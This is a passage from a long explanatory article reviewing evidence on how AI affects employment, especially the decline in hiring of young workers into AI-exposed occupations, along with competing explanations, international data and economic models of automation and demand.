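If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have 1,100 young workers. They have 890, which is 210 fewer, a gap of 19 percent. The gap consists of a fall of 110 from the original 1,000 and 100 in growth that exposed jobs missed. It would also be 19 percent if exposed jobs had stayed at 1,000 while the others grew to 1,235.

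A relative figure also double-counts young people who take other jobs instead of exposed ones. If each group of jobs started with 1,000 young workers, and 50 graduates who would have become programmers worked as nursing assistants instead, exposed jobs would have 950 young workers and the others 1,050. The gap would be 9.5 percent, although exposed jobs had shrunk by only 5 percent and all 50 people were working. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent. The 19 percent figure therefore reflects a change in which jobs young people hold much more than a fall in how many are employed.

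### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Employment in an occupation can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. If firms had been dismissing young workers in the highly exposed occupations, departures there would have fallen less. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged after 2022.

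News coverage can miss AI's effect on hiring. A company that cancels its graduate intake makes no announcement and pays no severance, and the people it would have hired never learn that the jobs existed.

The economists also separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists, using records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while occupations with the highest share of assistance had some of the fastest growth.

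Automation and assistance overlap with each other and with total use, so the researchers also estimated all three effects together. In occupations one standard deviation above average for automation, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 50, the difference was less than a point. Occupations with above-average assistance had slightly faster growth for workers over 40. With newer Claude records, the difference linked to automation was almost as large for young workers, at 8.4 points, but assistance was no longer linked to faster growth for them.

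This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump in office hiring to follow the way people use a chatbot. But Claude itself sorted the conversations into automation and assistance, and the records cover only one company's users. The automation might also be a result of the cuts, if firms that had already decided to do without juniors then gave the juniors' tasks to Claude.

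Another comparison in the paper draws on Polanyi's paradox. The researchers had a language model score more than 7,500 job titles for codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer, which would explain why age matters so much. However, the result for young workers disappears after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, so it may only reflect a weak market for graduates.

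### Why 16 percent and 19 percent are different measures

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the previous version of the study, reported a 16 percent relative decline with data to September 2025. The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different calculations, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the decline deepened within a year.

The 16 percent estimate controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. Suppose a software company loses customers and cuts its young programmers from 100 to 80 and its young warehouse staff from 50 to 40. Both groups shrank by a fifth, so there is no relative decline to count as an effect of AI. If the company cut the programmers to 70 instead, only the 12.5 percent drop from 80 to 70 would count. Without the control, all 30 lost programming jobs would count toward the exposed group's decline, and the lost customers would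 reduce that group's total the most because most of the company's young staff are programmers.

The 19 percent figure does not include this control. Without the control, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points, not three.

After the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, the controlled estimate of the relative decline for young workers shrank to about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth. In the next most exposed fifth, it was about 11 percent. Under the August 2025 version's stricter rules for choosing firms, the figures are about 5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 12 percent. The larger decline in the second group is odd because, if AI alone were responsible, the decline should be largest in the most exposed jobs, unless the 2023 ratings are wrong about which jobs those are.

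A range of 5 to 12 percent is a better guide to AI's effect than 19 percent, though the control can also hide some of that effect. If a company buys AI tools and stops hiring young people for any job, the control removes the decline from the estimate because it is company-wide. The control can't remove a shock that hits one occupation within a company for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

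Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Iscenko and Millet (2026) agreed that young workers in these fields were struggling but called the explanation flawed.

One objection is that higher interest rates, rather than AI, reduced hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs make firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but hardly at all on language models. The gap for young workers appears in both rate-sensitive and rate-insensitive occupations, and it kept growing after rates had peaked. The reply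 is fairly strong, but its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and doesn't separate younger from older workers. The measure may understate how much the 2022 rises hurt software companies and consultancies.

Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and then technology firms, the gap barely changed. They also found that young employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. By November 2022 it was roughly back where it started. The other 17 points of the fall came afterwards, whereas a simple correction for over-hiring would have stopped at the old level.

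The hardest objection to answer is that the decline began before AI tools could have had much effect. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other studies in the US and the UK found similar effects on young workers' hiring beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November that year, and few employers could have reorganised their recruitment around it by the end of December. A 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues is titled *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

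Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of this. With the firm-level control, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. The later date fits an AI explanation better, because by 2024 the models were more capable and more firms had bought them. But it also means that AI did not cause all of the 19 percent decline, which is measured from November 2022.

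### Remote work and degrees

Two other explanations are harder to separate from AI because they affect the same occupations. Juniors are easier to train in person than over video, so firms that went remote may have stopped wanting to hire them. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that once they accounted for remote work, exposure to AI no longer predicted the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same calculation on payroll records and found that exposure to AI still predicted the fall, while remote work didn't.

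Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by their role, while the payroll study defined them by age. Neither approach is clearly better, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

Education makes the largest difference. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms that appeared in the records from 2018.

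| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | 8.0 |

Chance could plausibly account for the last figure, and the 9.1 is only weakly significant.

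The estimate may fall from 17.9 to 9.1 points when education is held constant because something other than AI hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. In that case, 9.1 is closer to the truth. But AI may hurt graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach, and then holding education constant removes part of the effect being measured. One finding favours the second explanation. In occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, the differences by exposure were small. The estimate is therefore a range from about 9 to 18 points, and much of the debate is about which end is closer to the truth.

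### Whether other data agree

The payroll sample has a larger share of large firms and manufacturers than the American economy, and a smaller share of shops, restaurants and small businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers is 13.2 percentage points in the payroll records and 2.2 points in the survey, where it is within the margin of error of zero.

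In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did far better in the survey than in the payroll records. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of that difference. Some young people whom consultancies didn't hire may also have found desk jobs in hospitals or local government. The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest in the white-collar industries that Amodei's forecast was about, and 19 percent is too high for the economy as a whole.

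Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. They used their own measure, observed exposure, to identify highly exposed occupations, and tracked the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started jobs in them each month. Since ChatGPT's release, that share has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. The result is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such drop.

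Unemployment didn't rise even among young exposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory's method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point between exposed and unexposed workers, so it would have caught a doubling from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter of jobs. But it would probably miss a graduate who never got a first job, because the survey records an unemployed person's previous occupation and she has none. If she goes back to college, the survey doesn't count her as unemployed.

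Some of the evidence closest to the American pattern comes from France. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts ended, too, as in the American records. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

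Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. It links the fall to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. That is plausible, but the overlap between remote work and exposure to AI also complicates the American studies, and the article attributes the fall to AI without testing whether remote work itself explains it.

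The French researchers also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms. A firm can keep the same headcount while hiring fewer juniors if it also loses fewer staff, so the two findings are compatible. The comparison relies on firms' own reports of how much AI they use, and it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no measurable effect of chatbots on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a couple of percent. This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on the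 pay and hours of people who had jobs by 2024. It is weaker evidence about people who weren't hired, and the surveys were done before firms could give whole projects to AI agents.

Statistics Canada likewise found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would cause such a decline, which could hide a smaller effect of AI.

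### Firms that adopted AI

The comparisons by occupation all rely on whether AI could help with a job, not on whether the employer uses it. Some researchers therefore compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did this in 2025 with American résumés and job advertisements, and found that fewer people were entering junior roles.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms can mislead, even though it seems a more direct test. A company that already planned to run with fewer, more senior people may buy AI to help it do so. Firms that haven't adopted AI may hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it, in which case the comparison would understate AI's effect. And if adopters take customers from other firms, employment changes in both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because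 ADP conceals the identity of its clients. They compared states instead, and found that young employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most. That could be because those states have more technology companies.

Interviews give a rougher picture of what managers are doing. For its November 2026 report *Working with AI*, which shares its title with the Microsoft study of Copilot, Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because these companies chose to use Claude, they are probably ahead of most employers in adopting AI.

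### Growth in exposed jobs, and pay

In an October 2026 analysis for the Pew Research Center, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith found that employment grew faster in occupations more exposed to AI.

| Employment growth | Exposure score of 0 | Exposure score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −2.55% | 9.3% |
| Men | −4.9% | 17.8% |
| Women | −0.1% | 0.5% |

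These figures compare the average for 2017–2019 with the period from January 2023 to June 2026, so any jobs that exposed occupations gained during the pandemic count as growth, even if those occupations have shrunk since. An occupation that grew by 12 percent up to 2022 and then lost 2 percent would show growth of nearly 10 percent. The figures also cover workers of all ages. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. Pew's result is good evidence that exposed occupations haven't collapsed overall, and the payroll study doesn't find a collapse either, but Pew's result can't show whether firms are hiring fewer beginners.

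The two studies do agree about women. Smith found almost no growth for women in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper average declines for young women than for young men, because more young women than young men work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, for either continuing employees or new hires. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report by the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, and there was none for top earners.

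The payroll records leave out bonuses, commission and overtime, so they could miss part of a fall in earnings. But Edlich and Slok compared only 321 occupations, did not look at young workers separately, and set a threshold for exposure that few of those occupations would meet. The 24 percent figure for service workers could easily reflect one or two unusual occupations. Payroll records of individuals are better evidence on earnings, and employers are slow to cut the pay of people they have already hired.

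### Anthropic's own recruitment

Anthropic uses its own models more heavily than almost any other employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff while its use of AI agents has grown very quickly. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

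According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires at Anthropic since early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge.

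The number of junior staff can rise while their share falls. Anthropic's junior share fell while the company was growing fast, roughly tripling in size in a year. If a company with 1,000 technical staff, 21 percent of them junior, grows to 3,000 with 14 percent junior, its junior staff increase from 210 to 420. If it also makes three times as many technical hires, it hires as many juniors at 9 percent of the total as it did at 27 percent. At a company whose hiring hadn't grown, the same fall from 27 to 9 percent would mean two thirds fewer junior hires.

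Anthropic also had a reason to publish a flattering account of its product. The Guardian noted that the company could list on the stock market as early as November, and quoted researchers who questioned the report's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Because Anthropic competes for the best engineers, it might favour senior people regardless of AI. It is one unusual employer, useful mainly as an example of what heavy use of agents can look like.

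### Becoming an expert without a junior job

New radiologists and lawyers learn by doing routine work, which employers have paid for because somebody had to do it. If AI does that work for much less, firms lose their reason to employ beginners.

An invented trainee accountant shows how much the sums can change.

| Per year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Senior colleague's time spent teaching | $20,000 | $20,000 |
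| What her routine work would otherwise cost the firm | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Net cost of training her | $10,000 | $80,000 |

Suppose an accountant takes two years to train and is then worth $40,000 a year more to the firm than it pays her. Before AI, training her cost the firm $20,000, which it recovered in six months. With AI, training her costs $160,000, which takes four years to recover. If she leaves two years after her training ends, the firm loses $80,000, and the rival that hires her gets a trained accountant without paying for the training.

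Every firm would then prefer to hire people someone else has trained. The economist Luis Garicano calls this "the AI Becker problem", after Gary Becker, who pointed out in the 1960s that employers have little reason to pay for skills that a worker can take elsewhere. Garicano and Luis Rayo worked out the consequences in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Junior staff could accept lower pay, as apprentices once did, but in this example their salary would have to fall to zero to restore the old arrangement. Firms could also ask trainees to sign contracts that bind them for longer, or governments could pay for the training.

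Nobody can yet observe any harm from training fewer young workers. A firm that stopped hiring graduates in 2023 won't be short of people with ten years' experience until 2033. By then, AI models may do much of what experienced staff do now, so the lost training would matter less because fewer experts would be needed. If AI progress stalls, there will be a shortage of people able to check the models' work. Payroll records so far are consistent with this concern, since employment of experienced workers has held up in exposed jobs while hiring of junior workers has fallen.

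Experiments on learning give mixed results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies made the least experienced agents roughly a third more productive and had little effect on the best agents. When the assistant was out of service, agents who had used it still did better than before, so they had apparently learned from it. A beginner who becomes competent in two months instead of six costs less to train, which weakens the cost argument above.

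Programming experiments are less encouraging. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, and those without it averaged 67 percent. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code. Employers under pressure to deliver quickly will tend to encourage workers to have the assistant write the code.

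## Why can an exposed occupation keep or gain jobs?

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation by computers over "perhaps a decade or two". Five years later, the occupations it had rated high-risk employed about 7 percent more people. Exposed occupations can keep or gain jobs because cheaper output brings in more customers, because automation changes who can do the work, because some of the work still needs a person, and because employers are slow to adopt AI.

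### The 47 percent estimate and later checks

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these marks to nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk, and these made up 47 percent of US employment. Frey and Osborne considered only whether machines could replace workers and did not forecast employment, though many people quoted the 47 percent as if it were a forecast.

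The share of jobs counted as at high risk of automation depends heavily on the researchers' choices. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found that a probability cut-off of 0.5 would put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, while a cut-off of 0.9 would put only 31 percent there. They also objected to some of the original labels. For example, the original researchers had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although those occupations' O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and advising organisations on their accounts.

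Another objection is that machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title do different tasks. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey in which workers described what they did, and estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, the same as the average for the 21 mostly rich countries it covered. Even in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk, many workers spent time on tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. But 9 percent may be too low. Coelli and Borland traced most of the gap between this estimate and Frey and Osborne's to the survey data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupations and blurred the differences between safe and risky jobs.

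In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a reappraisal written ten years after their first paper, Frey and Osborne replied to the task-based estimates with the example of lamplighters. Nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost, so a count of the tasks a machine could do would have made the job look safe, yet it disappeared when cities changed the lamps. This is a good objection to reading a low exposure score as protection, and it applies to the 9 percent estimate as much as to the newer scores for language models.

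Employment records since then suggest that the risk ratings help somewhat in predicting which jobs will grow slowly, but very little in predicting how many will disappear.

- Coelli and Borland found that high-risk occupations in the United States grew by 7.4 percent between 2013 and 2018, against 10.9 percent for the rest, a gap that chance could explain. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk, nearly doubled to more than two million.
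- The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested the organisation's own estimate, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of all 38 occupations and the second-fastest growth.
- Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with American employment from 2019 to 2024. Jobs with high and moderate risk did worse than low-risk jobs, but wages rose in all three groups.

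The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as doomed and found that job loss in them had not generally accelerated since 1999. All these checks cover years before employers had capable AI agents, so they are strong evidence against the more alarming readings of the 2013 paper but much weaker evidence about how the models of 2026 will affect jobs.

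### When cheaper work brings more customers

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 translators, and software takes over 30 percent of their work free of charge. Each page now needs 0.7 times as much labour as before. If the agency passes the whole saving on, its price also falls to 0.7 of the old one, and customers order more pages. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The labour needed, as a share of the old amount, is the labour per page times the number of pages:

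labour needed = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

where s is the share of the work that the machine does.

| Elasticity (e) | Change in pages sold | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 70 |
| 0.5 | +20% | 84 |
| 1 | +43% | 100 |
| 1.5 | +71% | 120 |

Under the formula, the same software cuts jobs by 16 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and raises them by 20 percent if it is 1.5. When the elasticity is above 1, the formula predicts more jobs as the software does more of the work. Jensen Huang's argument about radiologists relies on demand growing in this way, though demand for scans also rose for reasons unrelated to price.

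The formula makes several assumptions that are often wrong. Translators' pay is usually only part of the price, because the agency also pays for sales staff, rent and project managers. If their pay makes up 40 percent of the price, automating 30 percent of their work lowers the price by only 12 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the agency then sells 21 percent more pages and needs 85 translators instead of 120. To keep all 100, it would need an elasticity of about 2.8, which is very high. The agency may also keep some of the saving. If labour is the whole cost but the agency passes on only half of the saving, it needs 89 translators.

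The elasticity can also change as the price falls. A company that gets its contracts translated for 30 percent less may start translating its manuals too, but it will eventually run out of documents worth translating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where automation may lower prices and increase online shopping, so total employment rises even though each warehouse needs fewer workers. If online shopping then stops growing while automation continues, warehouse employment falls.

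A single firm's experience can also be misleading. An agency that cuts its prices takes customers from its rivals, so it may hire translators even as the total number of translator jobs falls.

The formula leaves out growth in demand that has nothing to do with price, such as growth from a larger population or more foreign trade. If demand for translation grew by 2 percent a year for these reasons, the agency would need 102 translators after ten years instead of 84, and nobody would notice the jobs lost to software. If the same automation happened in one year, the agency would need only 85. The speed of change matters so much to Amodei's forecast because ordinary growth can hide the losses only if automation is gradual.

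### Why automating easy tasks and hard tasks has opposite effects

Demand doesn't explain why pay and employment often move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived 40 years ago.

| | Pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

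Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, the easy parts of an accounting clerk's job. The hard parts remained, such as finding out why two sets of accounts disagree. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the clerks who qualified could ask for higher pay. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training. Almost anyone could do the counting and stocking that remained, so employers had many more applicants and paid less.

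Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by language, assuming that a task described in rare, specialised words probably needs specialised knowledge. When automation and other changes raised the expertise an occupation required by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from required expertise.

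Average pay for accounting clerks rose 39 percent, but the number of jobs fell by about a third, so total pay in the occupation fell about 5 percent (1.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.95). Total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled, although their average pay fell. The growth of online retail must have created many of the inventory jobs, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the change in expertise.

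The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another, so a single tool can help some workers and hurt others. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but the main skill of an editorial assistant. Writing routine code is a minor chore for a senior software engineer, whose pay should rise when AI does it, but it is most of a junior engineer's skill. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level pay in software and perhaps raise employment, as people without deep technical skills enter the field.

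So far, payroll records on young workers show nearly the reverse, with fewer young people in exposed jobs and little change in their base pay. One likely reason is that making a job easier to enter doesn't help if employers have less of that work to give out. Autor and Thompson accept that removing tasks both reduces demand for workers and changes who qualifies, and for juniors the drop in demand may be the larger effect. The drywall machine that reportedly cuts training from four years to four months is closer to the inventory clerks' case, because every building still needs someone to run it.

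### Linked tasks, signatures and human company

Exposure scores rate each task separately, so they leave out the time it takes to hand a task to a machine and take it back. Suppose an analyst's report has three one-hour steps: collecting the figures, building a spreadsheet and writing up the findings. If she spends half an hour explaining the work to AI and half an hour checking the result each time, handing over a single step saves her no time.

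| Steps AI does | Hours of her work it replaces | Hours spent explaining and checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The spreadsheet and the write-up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A model that can do a third of a worker's job may save nothing until it can do several neighbouring steps. This helps explain how an occupation can be exposed for years without losing jobs, but it also means that the savings can arrive suddenly.

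The law keeps people in some jobs that AI could mostly do. Court reporters, who write down what people say in court, rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions a person still has to certify each transcript. As with radiologists, such a rule does more to keep a person signing the work than to preserve the hours of work.

Customers' preference for people also protects jobs, but unevenly. Frey and Osborne suggested in 2023, as a rule of thumb, that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. According to their paper, Amazon gives large suppliers such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI to negotiate small contracts that may not be worth a person's time. They expected many occupations without face-to-face contact, such as telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators, to vanish. Preferences can also change.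 People who insist on a human at a call centre might accept an AI that answered at once and solved the problem.

### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, combines several of these mechanisms into one classification. Richmond, an economist at OpenAI, asks four questions about each of 921 American occupations:

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the work?
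2. If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to make up for the saved labour?
3. Is a person still central to the remaining work, for legal, personal or physical reasons?
4. Are people already using AI for these tasks?

The answers sort occupations into four groups. The examples come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a shorter summary.

| Group | Share of jobs | Why | Examples | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
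|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little new demand | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little new demand | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough new demand | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers | 3.5% to 3.8% |
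| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear direction yet | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The label "reorganise" understates the risk to jobs. Richmond writes that employment in that group may decline because each lawyer or accountant can handle more work. That group and the highest-risk group together make up 42 percent of jobs, and the framework points towards fewer workers in both, though Richmond says plainly that the shares are not forecasts of job losses. OpenAI sells the models these employers would use, and it gains if customers and legislators read the figures as reassuring.

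The weakest part is the estimate of demand. Nobody has measured how strongly customers respond to price in all 921 occupations, so Richmond asked OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if it became 10 percent cheaper. Richmond reports that the answers largely agree with published research. But GPT-5.4's estimate of the elasticity for teachers was between 0.3 and 0.45, while the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. An answer about a 10 percent price cut also shows little about a 70 percent cut. Richmond accepts that AI could become so cheap that the labour it saves would outweigh any growth in demand.

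Actual use of AI is similar in the jobs at risk and the jobs expected to grow. Richmond estimates that work-related ChatGPT use covers 23.8 percent of task time in the first group and 22.7 percent in the second. Whether an occupation is classified as shrinking or growing therefore depends largely on a language model's guesses about what customers will do.

The unemployment figures neither support nor refute the classification. Unemployment rose most in the group with the least exposure, and by 0.3 points in each of the other three. The data also miss graduates who never got a first job, as does the survey that Massenkoff and McCrory used.

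### How slowly firms adopt AI

AI can't replace workers at a firm that doesn't use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the largest listed US companies had adopted AI by 2025. A language model scored each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the paragraphs about AI in the annual report it must file with the US securities regulator. Companies exaggerate less in these filings than in press releases, because the law forbids materially misleading statements.

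In 2025, 11 percent of the firms scored 5, and another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result. Together the two groups made up 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies account for about two thirds of the deeply integrated firms. Seventy percent of software and services companies scored 5. No bank or insurer did, and 85 percent of banks were still at the pilot stage.

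The scores are a rough guide to the automation of office work. Meta scored 5 partly because of its systems that rank posts and help advertisers find customers, which don't do an office worker's job. A firm whose staff all use a chatbot on their own initiative might score 1. A separate government survey had similar results, though. In April 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI for any business function in the previous two weeks. A month earlier, the figure for firms with at least 250 employees was 35.3 percent.

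Yu and colleagues give three reasons for the delay. First, a system has to be accurate enough to trust, and a firm that builds its own pays a large fixed cost, as the computer-vision estimates showed. Second, using AI well means reorganising the work, which can lower profits before it raises them. Technology companies without AI had an average profit margin of 14.4 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for those at the middle stage and 17.4 percent for those that had deeply integrated it. This fits a dip followed by a recovery, but the figures compare different firms, and more profitable companies may find AI easier to afford. Third, adopting AI is risky, and a firm that waits can learn from other firms' accidents.

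The researchers found no general fall in headcount among adopters and no clear rise in revenue per employee. They do list large job cuts in early 2026 that the companies linked to AI, including about 30,000 at Oracle and 16,000 at Amazon. The companies may have made some of these cuts to pay for AI rather than because AI could replace the employees. Broady and colleagues describe Oracle, for example, cutting staff while it spent more on data centres.

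Slow adoption only postpones job losses, but the delay gives workers time to retrain or retire and gives demand time to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs, one of the most exposed groups, to fall by 3.9 percent between 2024 and 2034, or about 762,000 jobs. At that pace, retirements alone could account for the decline. However, the share of large firms using AI in production has more than quadrupled in three years, so the decline could be faster.

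### If AI can do the whole job

Nearly all of these protections depend on machines doing only part of a job and people doing the rest. Many AI developers aim to build systems that can do everything a remote employee does, and such systems would remove most of the protections.

Growth in demand creates jobs only as long as the extra output still needs people. At an elasticity of 1.5, the demand formula implies that if software does 99 percent of the translators' work, the agency will sell 1,000 times as many pages and employ 1,000 translators instead of 100, but if software does all of it, the agency will employ none, however many pages it sells. No market grows a thousandfold because of a price cut, so employment would start to fall long before software could do every task.

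Expertise does not protect workers if no tasks remain for experts to specialise in. Links between tasks then put employees at a disadvantage, because a system that does all the steps needs no handovers. Adoption could also speed up, because a system that takes instructions and uses office software as an employee does would require less job redesign than one that replaces a single task. A new company could start with such systems instead of hiring staff.

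People might keep some work because they accept legal responsibility for it or because customers want to deal with a person. Even legal responsibility could stop protecting jobs, as the lamplighters' skill did. If courts accepted video as the official record, for example, nobody would need a certified transcript. Physical jobs would last longer, since robots are still cheaper than people for only a tiny share of work.

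The advantage of people and machines working together can also be temporary. Teams of a person and a computer once played better chess than either could alone, but computers kept improving until the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. They still expect most adults in 2030 to work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

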